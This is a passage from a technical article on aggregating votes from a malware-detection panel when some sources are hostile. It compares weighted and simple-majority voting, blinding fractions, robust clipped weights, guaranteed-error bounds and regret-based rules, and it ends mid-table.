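The adjusted weight for several options, ln(mp/(1 − p)), can make coordinated attacks more effective because it gives extra weight to agreement. Suppose the five-source panel chooses among four options, the scanner is right, and an attacker makes three of the users report the same wrong option. With plain log-odds weights, the attacker wins only if the remaining honest user also names that option, which has a 10% chance of happening. With the adjusted weights, the attacker wins if the honest user makes any mistake, and the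 chance of that is 30%.

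## How fast does the error grow when some sources turn hostile?

When there are only two options, hostile sources with positive weights do the most damage by backing the wrong option every time, because a true report can only help the right one. The decision is then correct only if the weight of the honest sources that are right, minus the weight of the honest sources that are wrong, exceeds the total weight of the hostile sources.

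The table applies this condition to the five-source panel. The decision maker doesn't know about the attack, so the weights don't change. These figures, like the panel's other error rates below, are new calculations from the sources' competences.

| Hostile sources | Error of weighted voting | Error of simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| One user | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Two users | 13.6% | 53.5% |
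| Three users | 33.5% | 100% |
| All four users | 100% | 100% |
| The scanner | 76.0% | 34.8% |

If one user is hostile, weighted voting succeeds only when the scanner is right and at least one of the three honest users agrees with it, which has a probability of 0.95 × (1 − 0.3³), or 92.4%. When the scanner is wrong, the result is always wrong, because it takes all four users to outvote the scanner and the hostile one never votes for the right answer.

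Simple majority voting does much worse against hostile sources. With two of them, the vote is correct only if all three honest sources are right. This happens 46.6% of the time, so a coin toss would be more accurate.

### Why it matters which source is hostile

An honest source with competence p and weight w adds (2p − 1)w to the margin on average, while a hostile source always subtracts w. When a source turns hostile, the average margin therefore falls by 2pw, which is 5.59 for the scanner but only 1.19 for a user. The full panel's average margin is 4.01, so it stays positive if three users turn hostile but not if the scanner does.

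Under simple majority, every source has a weight of 1 and the average margin is 2.5 votes. Capturing the scanner reduces that margin by 1.9 votes and capturing a user reduces it by 1.4, so the attacker's choice of target matters much less than under weighted voting.

Log-odds weights protect the panel against hostile users because two or three of them can't outvote the scanner and one honest user. But if the scanner is hostile, the panel is wrong unless all four users are right. If the attacker controls the scanner and one user, weighted voting always fails, while simple majority still succeeds 34% of the time. Weighting is therefore a good choice if the scanner is much harder to compromise than the users' accounts, but a poor one if the scanner is the easiest target.

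### Blocking a report or changing it

Blocking an honest source's report removes its weight from one side. Reversing the report also adds that weight to the other side, so it moves the margin twice as far. The next table compares these attacks, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

| Attack | Error of weighted voting | Error of simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Block one user's report, chosen in advance | 5.0% | 13.7% |
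| Block the scanner's report | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Block any one report after seeing all five | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| Change any one report after seeing all five | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Blocking one user does little harm. The scanner then outweighs the three remaining users and decides alone, so the error is the scanner's 5.0%.

Blocking the scanner leaves four users with equal weights, so the two rules become the same. Their error of 21.6% is high, but a scanner that sends false reports would raise the error of weighted voting to 76.0%. This is a strong argument for the protected hardware Madsen describes, which turns false reports into missing ones. The decision maker can see that a report is missing and ask for it again or postpone the decision, but can't tell a changed report from a genuine one.

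Seeing the reports before blocking one helps the attacker only slightly, raising the error from 21.6% to 25.5%. If the scanner is right and only one user agrees with it, the attacker blocks the scanner, and the other three users outvote the one who is right. If two users agree with the scanner, blocking it leaves a tie. If all four users correctly overrule the scanner, the attacker blocks one of them. Otherwise, the attacker has no reason to interfere, because the panel is already wrong or will be right anyway.

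An attacker who can change a report after seeing all of them does far more damage. The panel then succeeds only if all five sources are right, which happens 22.8% of the time. If the scanner is right but even one user is wrong, the attacker can win by reversing the scanner's report. This attack is slightly worse than permanent control of the scanner because the attacker can change a user's report instead when the scanner makes a mistake that the four users would have corrected.

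### A bound for larger groups

Listing every combination of reports is impractical for a large group. The bound below is newly derived, but the derivation starts by applying the Kearns–Saul inequality in the same way Berend and Kontorovich did for groups without hostile sources. Let Φ_H be the committee potential of the honest sources, and let W_B be the total weight of the hostile ones.

The honest sources' margin averages 2Φ_H, and the decision is wrong if the margin is W_B or less. For this to happen, the weight of the honest sources that are right must fall below its average by at least

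x = Φ_H − W_B/2.

The factor of 1/2 appears because each unit of weight that moves from the right side to the wrong side reduces the margin by two. The Kearns–Saul inequality gives, for any positive t,

probability of a shortfall of at least x ≤ exp(Φ_H·t²/2 − t·x).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = x/Φ_H, where it equals exp(−x²/(2Φ_H)). Substituting for x gives

error ≤ exp( −(2Φ_H − W_B)² / (8Φ_H) ), provided that W_B < 2Φ_H.

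The condition requires the hostile weight to be smaller than the honest sources' average margin, which keeps t positive. If W_B is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier bound of exp(−Φ/2).

Berend and Kontorovich give a bound of the same form for estimated weights, which replaces W_B with the largest total error the estimates could contain. The form is the same because hostile sources and estimation errors both reduce the margin by at most a known amount. One hostile user has the same effect on the bound as an error of 0.21 in the weight of each of the other four sources, if all those errors favoured the wrong option.

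For the five-source panel, the bound is 58% with one hostile user and 82% with two, while the true errors are 7.6% and 13.6%. If the scanner is hostile, the bound doesn't apply, because the scanner's weight of 2.94 exceeds the users' average margin of 1.36. The bound is too loose to predict a small panel's error, but it correctly distinguishes an attack that usually leaves the panel's answer right from one that usually makes it wrong.

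The bound is more useful for showing how many extra sources a group needs. A hundred honest sources with competence 0.7 have an error of at most 0.02%. Getting the same bound takes about 213 sources if a tenth of them are hostile, and about 890 if a fifth are. The number grows this quickly because hostile sources reduce both the honest potential and the margin, and the exponent depends on the square of the remaining margin.

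### What share of hostile sources can a large group tolerate?

As a group grows, the share of correct reports settles close to its average, so for sources with equal competence p, we can find the largest tolerable attack by comparing averages. Its size depends on when the attacker acts. The three limits below are our own derivations.

Suppose the attacker captures a fraction a of the sources before they report. The honest sources have an average margin of (1 − a)(2p − 1) per member of the group, and the hostile ones subtract a. The group succeeds if

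(1 − a)(2p − 1) > a, which means a < 1 − 1/(2p).

Suppose instead that the attacker can see every report and change a fraction a of them. A fraction p of the reports are right, and the attacker changes only those. The right answer keeps its majority if p − a > 1/2, so a must be less than (2p − 1)/2. If the attacker can only withhold reports, the right answer wins as long as p − a > 1 − p, so a must be less than 2p − 1.

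| Competence of each source | Captured before reporting | Changed after the attacker sees them | Withheld after the attacker sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 45% | 90% |

Capturing sources in advance is less efficient than changing reports because some captured sources would have been wrong anyway. With competence 0.7, an attacker who captures ten sources turns only seven right reports into wrong ones on average. An attacker who withholds reports has to target exactly twice as many as one who changes them. An attacker who blocks sources without seeing their reports can't defeat a large group unless almost none are left, because the remaining reports are still right 70% of the time.

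In a large group, the error rises abruptly as the hostile share grows. With 1,000 users of competence 0.7, the error is about 2% if 250 are hostile and about 80% if 300 are. With 350 hostile users, the group is almost always wrong. Adding sources therefore reduces the error only when the hostile share is below the limit, and increases it when the share is above.

These limits apply to sources with equal competence. When competences differ, the tolerable share depends on which sources the attackers can reach. In a large group with the same mix as the panel, one scanner for every four users, weighted voting fails once attackers control 14% of all sources if they capture only scanners. If they can capture only users, it tolerates up to 68%, so the honest sources can win even when heavily outnumbered. Simple majority varies much less, failing at 29% if attackers capture the scanners first and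 at 36% if they capture only users.

### When do the reports become useless to any rule?

Engineers have studied a closely related problem in sensor networks. Each sensor decides whether a signal is present and sends its answer to a *fusion centre*, which makes the final decision. Byzantine sensors may send the centre anything. *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) reviews the research on such attacks.

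Much of this work is about finding the *blinding* fraction, the smallest share of Byzantine sensors that can make the reports worthless. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) define it as the point at which the best possible rule does no better than a guess based on the prior probabilities. Blinding is a stronger condition than defeating one particular voting rule.

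The blinding fraction depends on what the attackers know. In a 2009 paper, Stefano Marano, Vincenzo Matta and Lang Tong assumed that the hostile sensors know the truth. Kailkhura and colleagues object that this assumption is unrealistic, but accept that it bounds what attackers can do.

To calculate the fraction for two options, suppose each source is hostile with probability a and hostile sources always lie. If the app is malware, a source reports "malware" with probability (1 − a)p. If the app is clean, it does so with probability (1 − a)(1 − p) + a. The report is useless when these are equal, which gives

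(1 − a)(2p − 1) = a, or a = 1 − 1/(2p).

*Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2015) gives a general condition for how much contamination makes two hypotheses impossible to tell apart, and the same equation follows from it.

Simple majority has this same limit when sources are captured in advance. So in a large group of equally competent sources, no other rule can tolerate a larger share of attackers who know the truth. At competence 0.7, every rule can be defeated if 29% of the sources are attackers. If attackers control a larger share, they can stay undetectable by lying only part of the time, so a decision maker would gain nothing by reversing the majority to exploit their lies.

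Other descriptions of the 2009 result give a different figure. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) puts the blinding fraction at 50% in every case, at least for large networks. *The Internet of Things* (2018) gives the necessary condition that the sensors make vector observations, meaning several measurements each.

We can see from the equation above why this condition matters. Suppose every user runs five independent tests on the same app, each with competence 0.7, and reports all the results. The majority of one honest user's tests is right 83.7% of the time, so the blinding fraction rises from 29% to 40%. As users run more tests, an honest user's majority becomes almost certain to be right, and the fraction approaches 50%. It can't go higher, because hostile sources that make up half the total can always imitate what honest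 sources would report if the other option were correct.

Kailkhura and colleagues also get a threshold of 50%, but for a different reason. In their model, hostile sensors have no access to the truth and can only reverse their own readings. A hostile sensor with competence 0.7 that always does this is wrong 70% of the time, whereas one with access to the truth could be wrong every time. If half the sensors are hostile and always reverse their readings, they exactly cancel the information from the honest half, whatever the sensors' competence. If they reverse only half their readings, they can't blind the fusion centre unless every sensor is hostile.

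An attacker's ignorance of the truth protects a small panel much less than a large one. One user who always reverses their own opinion raises the error of weighted voting to 6.3%, compared with 7.6% for a user who knows the truth. A scanner that reverses its own result raises the error to 72%, compared with 76% if its attacker knows the truth. The scanner is right so often that this knowledge helps the attacker little.

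The same idea appears in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015). If each sensor is independently hostile with probability 1/2 and all the hostile ones reverse their readings, the fusion centre's decision is no better than a coin toss.

Reversing every reading isn't always the best attack. Kailkhura and colleagues give an example in which a signal is present 90% of the time, and each sensor detects it with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. An "absent" reading is then wrong two times in three, so an attacker who wants each report to be wrong as often as possible leaves "absent" readings unchanged and reverses only the "present" ones. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) also finds that constant reversal doesn't necessarily cause the greatest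 loss. One reason is that a source known to reverse every reading is as informative as one known to report its readings unchanged.

More detailed reports can also make the attacker's task harder. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013), a sensor chooses among M symbols that represent different levels of its measurement, and the attacker doesn't know where the boundaries between the levels are. Security improves greatly as M grows, because hostile sensors that replace each symbol with another at random must make up (M − 1)/M of all sensors to turn the reports into pure noise. That is half the sensors for two symbols and three quarters for four. An attacker who knows the truth and what the symbols mean could do much better.

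In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) study radio devices that jointly check whether a frequency is free. They find that attackers don't need to know the devices' detection and false-alarm rates to mount the best attack, and that the damage depends mainly on the fraction of hostile devices, not on the state of the radio channels. That fraction is a poor guide to the damage on a panel with very unequal weights. The scanner and a single user are each one source in five, but capturing the scanner causes ten times as much error as capturing the user.

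### Lowering weights to allow for hostility

In sensor networks, the log-odds rule is called the Chair–Varshney rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* points out that applying it under attack requires knowing which sensors are hostile and how often they reverse their reports. A decision maker rarely knows this, but may have a rough idea of how likely each source is to be hostile.

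Let π now stand for that probability, and assume that a hostile source always lies. A source with competence p is then right only if it's both honest and correct, which has probability p(1 − π). Putting this into the log-odds formula gives a lower weight:

w = ln( p(1 − π) / (1 − p(1 − π)) ).

A source with probability π of being hostile can have a weight of at most ln((1 − π)/π), which it has if it never makes an honest mistake. This maximum is 4.60 if π is 1%, 2.94 if it's 5% and 2.20 if it's 10%. In the model of Wang and colleagues, honest sources never err, so every source would have its maximum weight.

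The adjustment matters most for sources that seem nearly perfect. A source that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would normally have a weight of 9.21, but a 1% chance that it is hostile cuts this to 4.59. Further evidence of its competence can hardly raise the weight, because the remaining doubt is about who controls it. The same 1% chance lowers the weight of one of the panel's users by only 0.03.

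The panel can also use this adjustment to decide when to trust its scanner less. Suppose only the scanner might be hostile. Weighted voting differs from simple majority only if the scanner and one user outweigh the other three users, so the scanner's weight must exceed that of two users, 1.69. Once π passes about 11%, the scanner's adjusted competence drops below 0.845, its weight falls below 1.69, and the best weighted rule is simple majority. If the scanner's attacker doesn't know the truth and can only reverse its result, the switch comes at about 12%. Above 47%, a scanner that gives the wrong answer whenever it's hostile would be wrong more often than right, and the safe choice is to ignore it.

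The damage table leads to the same conclusion. Switching to simple majority adds 5.1 percentage points of error if the scanner is honest and removes 41.2 points if it's hostile. The two methods therefore have the same average error when the chance of hostility is about 11%. At a 5% chance, the average error is 8.1% with the original weights and 10.9% with simple majority. At a 20% chance, it is 18.9% with the original weights and 14.7% with simple majority.

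The result is different if every source is independently hostile with the same probability π. As π rises from zero, the scanner's weight at first shrinks proportionally faster than the users' weights, but it never falls below about 3.2 times a user's weight, so the panel never switches to simple majority. As π rises further, the users' weights shrink proportionally faster because the users were already closer to guessing. Above about 17%, the scanner outweighs all four users combined and decides alone. At 29%, the blinding fraction for sources with competence 0.7, the users' weights reach zero. Strong suspicion of every source is therefore a reason to rely more on the best one, rather than less as when only that source is suspect.

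Robust statistics gives an independent reason to limit weights. In 1965, Peter Huber studied tests between two hypotheses when a small fraction of each observation's distribution could be anything. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) describes the best test against the worst case, a *clipped* version of the usual one that adds up the evidence but limits how much any single observation can contribute. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026), Huber's guarantee holds for any finite number of observations, so it covers a panel of five as well as a large network.

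The method finds the two allowed distributions, one for each hypothesis, that are hardest to tell apart. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that this turns the robust problem into an ordinary test between those two distributions, whose likelihood ratio stays between fixed limits. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* reproduces Huber's equation for the upper limit. For a source with two possible reports, putting its competence into this equation gives exactly the odds p(1 − π) to 1 − p(1 − π). The adjusted weight is therefore the clipped weight from Huber's theory.

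A limit on weights lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing With Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Yan and Mo (2018) treat this as a trade-off between security and efficiency, because they expect attacks to be sporadic and sensors to work normally for long periods. If the panel's scanner is hostile in only one decision out of a hundred, weighted voting has an average error of 5.3%, while simple majority has 9.9%. Keeping the scanner's larger weight is then better if all decisions matter equally. But if the attacker lies only on the decision that matters most, weighted voting has a 76% chance of getting that decision wrong.

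## What error can be guaranteed whatever the attackers report?

A decision maker usually can't tell whether an attacker controls the scanner, a few users or nobody, but may have some idea of how likely each source is to be hostile. Muller and colleagues showed in 2020 how to use these probabilities to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a wrong decision that holds whatever the hostile sources report. Wang and colleagues extended the method in 2024.

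The method replaces competence with a source's *honesty probability*, h, which is the probability that no attacker controls it. Honesty and competence can be very different. A user who is certain to be honest may be careless and often wrong, and a hostile account may have told the truth every time so far. Wang and colleagues also assume that honest sources never make mistakes, which matters a great deal for the panel.

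### Which sources could be honest?

A *realisation* is one possible set of honest sources, with all other sources hostile, and exactly one realisation is true. Three sources have eight realisations, ranging from {1, 2, 3}, in which all three are honest, to the empty set, in which all three are hostile.

Each realisation limits which reports the decision maker can receive. Suppose the options are A, B and C, and A is correct. If sources 1 and 2 are honest, both report A and only source 3's report can vary, so the possible combinations are AAA, AAB and AAC. If only source 1 is honest, nine combinations are possible, and if no source is honest, all 27 are. Wang and colleagues call the set of possible combinations the *attack space* of the realisation.

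A rule is *safe* (Wang and colleagues say "non-manipulable") under a realisation if it picks the correct option for every set of reports in the attack space, whichever option is correct. Simple majority among three sources is safe under {1, 2}, because two true reports win whatever source 3 reports. It is unsafe under {1}, because sources 2 and 3 can both report the wrong option. A rule that is safe with one set of honest sources stays safe when more sources are honest, because attackers then have fewer reports to choose from.

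The probability of a realisation depends on neither the rule nor the attackers' strategy, so reasoning about realisations avoids the problem that made the log-odds derivation fail. If a rule is safe under the true realisation, it is correct whatever strategy the attackers use.

### Why some realisations can't both be safe

Suppose someone wants a rule that is always correct if only source 1 is honest, and also always correct if only sources 2 and 3 are honest. No such rule exists:

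1. Suppose source 1 reports A, while sources 2 and 3 report B.
2. These reports can arrive when A is correct and only source 1 is honest.
3. They can also arrive when B is correct and only sources 2 and 3 are honest.
4. The rule gives the same answer to the same reports, so it is wrong in one of these cases.

The argument works for any two realisations unless they share a source, because that source would have to report both A and B.

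Wang and colleagues prove that sharing a source is also enough. Suppose every two realisations in a collection have a source in common, and the rule picks an option whenever all the members of one of these realisations report it. The rule never has to pick two options at once, because the source that two realisations share can report only one. If a realisation in the collection is true, all its members report the correct option, so the rule picks it.

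A realisation and its complement (all the other sources) never share a source, so at most one of them can be safe. At least half of all realisations are therefore unsafe under any rule. The five-source panel has 32 realisations, so at most 16 can be safe, and the rule determines which ones.

Mathematicians call a collection of sets an *intersecting family* if every two of them overlap. The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem on such families implies that a rule can be safe under at most four of the ten realisations in which exactly two of the panel's five sources are honest. Weighted voting reaches that limit, because the scanner and any one user outweigh the other three users. Simple majority isn't safe under any of the ten.

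### The guaranteed error

If the true realisation is safe, the decision is correct. If it is unsafe, the attackers may have a set of reports that leads to the wrong decision, and in the worst case they always use it. The *guaranteed error* is the largest error probability that any attacker behaviour can cause. It therefore equals the total probability of the unsafe realisations. A rule is *ε-robust* if its guaranteed error is at most ε.

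This total is exact for any rule that treats the options alike, as weighted voting does. For a rule that favours one option, it can be too high, because some realisations may be unsafe only when the other option is correct.

Since a rule can be safe under only one realisation from each complementary pair, the best it could do is be safe under the more probable one every time. Take three sources with honesty probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose that whether one source is honest is independent of whether the others are. The probability that only sources 1 and 2 are honest is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224. The other realisations work the same way:

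| More probable realisation | Probability | Its complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.336 | Nobody honest | 0.024 |
| {1, 2} | 0.224 | {3} | 0.036 |
| {1, 3} | 0.144 | {2} | 0.056 |
| {1} | 0.096 | {2, 3} | 0.084 |

Source 1 belongs to every realisation in the left-hand column, so a rule that always follows source 1 is safe under all four. Its guaranteed error is 20%, which is the sum of the right-hand column and the probability that source 1 is hostile. Simple majority is safe under {2, 3} instead of {1}, which raises the guaranteed error to 21.2%.

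In this example, sources 2 and 3 don't improve the guarantee. If source 3's honesty probability rose to 0.65, simple majority would become the best rule, with a guaranteed error of 19.3%.

### Following the most probable realisation

Wang and colleagues propose a rule, Most Probable Realisation, that finds the best choice for any set of reports. The decision maker lists the realisations that could have produced the reports, finds the most probable one, and picks the option its members support. Muller and colleagues called the rule "most plausible realisations" in the 2020 paper and presented simple majority as a special case.

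Suppose the three sources report A, C and C. The probability that only source 1 is honest is 0.096. The probability is 0.084 that only sources 2 and 3 are honest, 0.056 that only source 2 is, and 0.036 that only source 3 is. The case where no source is honest doesn't favour any option. The most probable realisation is {1}, so the rule picks A.

The decision maker doesn't need to check every realisation if all the honesty probabilities are above 1/2. Switching a source from hostile to honest multiplies a realisation's probability by h/(1 − h), where h is that source's honesty probability, and this ratio is greater than 1 when h is above 1/2. The most probable realisation behind an option is therefore the one in which all its supporters are honest.

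The same multiplication connects the rule to weighted voting. Let P(r) be the probability of realisation r. If everyone is hostile, the probability is the product of all the factors 1 − h, and each honest source multiplies it by h/(1 − h). Taking logarithms gives

ln P(r) = (sum of ln(1 − h) over all sources) + (sum of ln(h/(1 − h)) over the sources in r).

The first sum is the same for every realisation. The second is the total weight of the honest sources, where each source's weight is the log-odds of its honesty instead of its competence. The most probable realisation is therefore the one whose honest sources have the most total weight, so the rule makes the same decisions as weighted majority voting with these weights. For the three sources, the weights are 1.386, 0.847 and 0.405, so source 1 outweighs the other two combined.

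This also explains why no rule can guarantee a lower error. In the more probable realisation of each complementary pair, the honest sources hold more than half the total weight. They all support the correct option and nobody can outvote them, so weighted majority voting is safe. No rule can be safe under both realisations in a pair, so the best any rule can do is be safe under the more probable one.

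The proof requires independence only in whether each source is hostile. Hostile sources can still coordinate their reports, since the attack space includes every combination of reports. If an attacker captures several sources together, their honesty is no longer independent, and the rule may not be the best one.

### A ceiling instead of an exact error

The calculation is the same as for weighted voting without attackers, with honesty probabilities in place of competences, so the earlier numbers can be reused. If the panel's 0.95 and 0.7 were honesty probabilities, weighted voting would have a guaranteed error of 4.6%, the same as its exact error when they are competences. Condorcet's figures also apply, so thirteen sources with honesty probability 0.8 guarantee a correct decision at least 99.3% of the time.

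The panel errs 4.6% of the time if the sources' probabilities are competences, but at most 4.6% of the time if they are probabilities of honesty, because hostile sources sometimes tell the truth. Wang and colleagues say their method gives minimum probabilities of being right, while ordinary weighted voting gives exact ones.

The rule with the lowest worst-case error doesn't always have the lowest error in practice. With honesty probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, following source 1 guarantees an error of at most 20%, and simple majority guarantees at most 21.2%. But if each hostile source lies only half the time, independently of the others, following source 1 has an error of 10%, while simple majority has 5.9%. Choosing the rule with the better guarantee would then add about four percentage points of error to reduce the worst-case error by about one.

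A ceiling on the error is also only as reliable as the honesty probabilities used to calculate it. If source 1 is really honest with probability 0.6, following it can be wrong 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues take these probabilities as given and leave estimating them to other methods. Estimating honesty is harder than estimating competence, because a hostile source can answer test questions correctly.

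With more than two options, the plain weight, ln(h/(1 − h)), still gives the best guarantee, because hostile sources can all agree on the same wrong answer. Adding ln m suits accidental errors spread among m wrong options. With five or more options, it would let three of the panel's users outweigh the scanner and the fourth user. If 0.95 and 0.7 are honesty probabilities, this raises the guaranteed limit on the error from 4.6% to 9.7%.

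### Sources that are more likely hostile than honest

If a source's honesty probability is below 1/2, adding it to a realisation makes that realisation less probable. The most probable realisation therefore never includes such a source, and the rule ignores its report. The log-odds formula instead gives the source a negative weight, which reverses its report.

Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches using sources with honesty probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, which give log-odds weights of 0.619, 0.405 and −0.323. With two options, the rule picks the option that sources 1 and 2 report whenever they agree. When they disagree, source 3's negative weight is large enough to decide the outcome, and the rule picks the option that source 3 did not report.

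When sources 1 and 2 disagree, the rule picks the wrong option if source 3 reports the correct one. An honest source 3 does this, and a hostile one can choose to, so in the worst case every such disagreement leads to a wrong decision. If sources 1 and 2 are both hostile, they can both report the wrong option. The rule is therefore safe only when both are honest, which has probability 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39.

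The table compares this with two other ways of treating source 3.

| Treatment of source 3 | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy if hostile sources always lie |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and follow source 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Count it equally in a simple majority | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Give it a negative weight | 39% | 66.3% |

Compared with ignoring source 3, reversing its report raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points if hostile sources always lie, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 26 points. A test in which the attackers never adapt would show only the gain. Bai and colleagues also advise ignoring sources like this one.

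### When honest sources make mistakes

Wang and colleagues assume that honest sources never err, which they call the strong assumption of honesty. They defend it for questions with one true answer where the honest sources all have the same evidence, and give malware as an example. Under this assumption, any disagreement proves that at least one source is hostile. They accept that the assumption doesn't suit investment experts with different backgrounds, buyers who rate a seller according to taste, or sensors that malfunction. They also refer to the 2020 paper, which sorts applications into those where the assumption is realistic, those where it is only a modelling trick, and those that need a weaker assumption.

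Malware is a weaker example than it seems, because the panel's scanner and users often disagree even when there is no attacker. The scanner misses some malware, and the users are wrong 30% of the time.

Suppose each of the five sources has a 5% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. If honest sources never erred, all five would have equal weights, and simple majority would be wrong at most 0.12% of the time, whatever the attackers reported. But with the panel's actual competences, simple majority can be wrong 14.2% of the time. Assuming that honest sources never err therefore understates the worst-case error by a factor of more than 100 and also leads to the wrong choice of rule.

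The paper's remedy, which counts honest mistakes as hostility, works better here. The scanner is honest and correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and each user with probability 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. Using these numbers as honesty probabilities restores the scanner's larger weight and gives a guaranteed error of 9.0%.

With two options, a hostile source can do no more harm than a mistaken honest one, so this remedy isn't pessimistic. The 9.0% is the panel's true worst-case error, as long as honest mistakes are independent.

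Counting honest mistakes as hostile can greatly overstate the error when there are more than two options, because honest mistakes tend to scatter. Suppose five honest sources with competence 0.7 choose among eleven options, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of the ten wrong ones. If the option with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random, the group errs 4.7% of the time. Counting the mistakes as hostile gives 16.3%, because the calculation allows all the mistaken sources to choose the same wrong option.

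### A different yardstick: regret

Honest mistakes are often not independent. For example, all four users might miss the same new kind of malware. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) allows the truthful experts' mistakes to depend on one another in any way.

In the basic model, n experts choose between two options and k of them are hostile. The truthful experts are all equally accurate. The hostile ones know the correct option, see every truthful report and can work together. The decision maker sees only how many experts reported each option, so it can't give experts different weights.

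Guo and Kong judge a rule by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than an ideal decision maker who sees only the truthful reports and knows exactly how they relate to the correct option and to each other. The best rule is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. They prefer regret to plain error because some groups of experts are so uninformative that every rule does badly, which makes it impossible to tell a good rule from a poor one by worst-case error.

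In Wang and colleagues' model, the two benchmarks are nearly the same because honest sources never err. Someone who knew which sources were honest would therefore always be right if at least one was.

Guo and Kong prove that the best rule for making a decision is to discard k reports for each option and follow one of the remaining reports at random. Suppose two of ten experts are hostile, and seven of the ten report malware. Discarding two reports from each side leaves five for malware and one for clean, so the decision is "malware" with probability 5/6. If the decision maker can instead state a probability, and the loss is its distance from the truth, the best answer is also 5/6. This is a *truncated mean*, an average taken after dropping the highest and lowest scores. With more than two options, the random rule still discards k reports for each one.

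If both options are equally likely, the truthful experts have competence p under either option, and a fraction a of all the experts are hostile, Guo and Kong's formula for the largest regret simplifies to

regret = (1 − a)(1 − p)/(1 − 2a).

For experts with competence p = 0.7, the error that can be guaranteed is 30% if none are hostile, 33.8% if a tenth are and 40% if a fifth are. It reaches 50% when 29% are hostile, which is the blinding fraction for this competence. Beyond that point, the best rule gives the same answer whatever the experts report.

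The number of experts doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more experts at the same hostile fraction doesn't improve the guarantee. This is very different from Condorcet's theorem, because the truthful experts' mistakes can be correlated in the worst possible way. For example, suppose there are ten truthful experts and one hostile one. When an app is malware, exactly five of the truthful experts are right in 60% of cases, and all ten are right in the rest. When it is clean, exactly four are right in half of cases, and all ten are right in the other half. Each truthful expert can still have competence 0.7.

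The hostile expert can then make simple majority fail 60% of the time for malware and 50% for clean apps, an average of 55%. An ideal decision maker would never be wrong, because malware always produces five or ten truthful reports of "malware", while a clean app produces six or none. Simple majority fails so often because its answer switches completely at six votes, and the mistakes in this example are arranged around that point. The random rule has no such point, and its error is only 33.3%.

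That protection comes with a much higher error rate when experts do err independently. With 100 truthful experts of competence 0.7 and ten hostile ones who always lie, simple majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The random rule is still wrong 33.3% of the time, because it ends up following a single report.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, also use worst-case regret, but for groups with no hostile members, and assume that the experts' information is independent once the correct option is fixed. The experts choose partly at random, but are more likely to choose an option the better it looks to them. If their choices are random enough, simple majority has the smallest worst-case regret. The case for following one randomly chosen expert therefore rests on allowing any kind of dependence between the experts, and is weak when the decision maker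 has good reason to think they are independent.

The random rule also requires the decision maker to know k. Guo and Kong find that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in estimating k.

Guo and Kong also study forecasts judged by squared error, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best forecast is more cautious. With equally likely options, competence 0.7 and a tenth of the experts hostile, it always stays between 34% and 66%. Computing it requires the experts' accuracy and the prior probability of each option. If both are unknown, the best forecast is always 50%. In their more general model, which allows a wider range of reports and more kinds of relations between the experts' information, even a small group of hostile experts can do serious damage.

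They tested the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They trained 100 classifiers, each on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, to decide whether an image belonged to a particular class, such as cats. They then added hostile classifiers that either always contradicted the truthful majority or answered at random.

When the hostile classifiers always contradicted the majority, the random rule and simple majority were both about 96% accurate, compared with 98% for a model trained on all the images. Following a random classifier without discarding any reports did much worse, especially as the number of hostile classifiers grew. Under squared error, the cautious forecast did best against this attack, with simple majority close behind. Against a few classifiers that answered at random, the cautious forecast was too cautious, and a plain average of the reports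 did better than it.

Simple majority did well because the truthful classifiers were each right about 85% to 90% of the time, and their mistakes rarely left the vote close enough for the hostile ones to change the result. The experiment therefore supports using simple majority with accurate classifiers trained this way, but it doesn't test the kind of dependence that makes simple majority's worst case so bad.

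## What changes when attackers act together or influence who is asked?

The guaranteed error already allows for attackers who coordinate their reports. But the calculations so far assumed that whether one source is honest is independent of whether another is. If one person runs three accounts and one of them is hostile, the other two are hostile as well. Multiplying the sources' honesty probabilities then gives the wrong probability for each realisation (each possible set of honest sources).

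Computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack* when one attacker controls many accounts. According to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, Douceur coined the term in 2002, naming it after a book about a patient with sixteen personalities.

Attackers can also influence which sources the decision maker asks. Suppose an app store has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them hostile, and asks five about a new app. If it picks the five at random from all accounts, the chance of a hostile majority is below 1%. If it picks them at random from volunteers, and every hostile account volunteers but only one in ten honest accounts does, the chance rises to about 55%. This is a realistic worry for online ratings. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) estimates that on average only a small fraction of honest users, such as 1% or 0.1%, vote on any one item.

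Wang and colleagues point out that attackers may concentrate on one decision or spread out over many. The table shows how much this matters for a simple majority of three sources, where each source is honest with probability 2/3 in every row.

| When the sources are hostile | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
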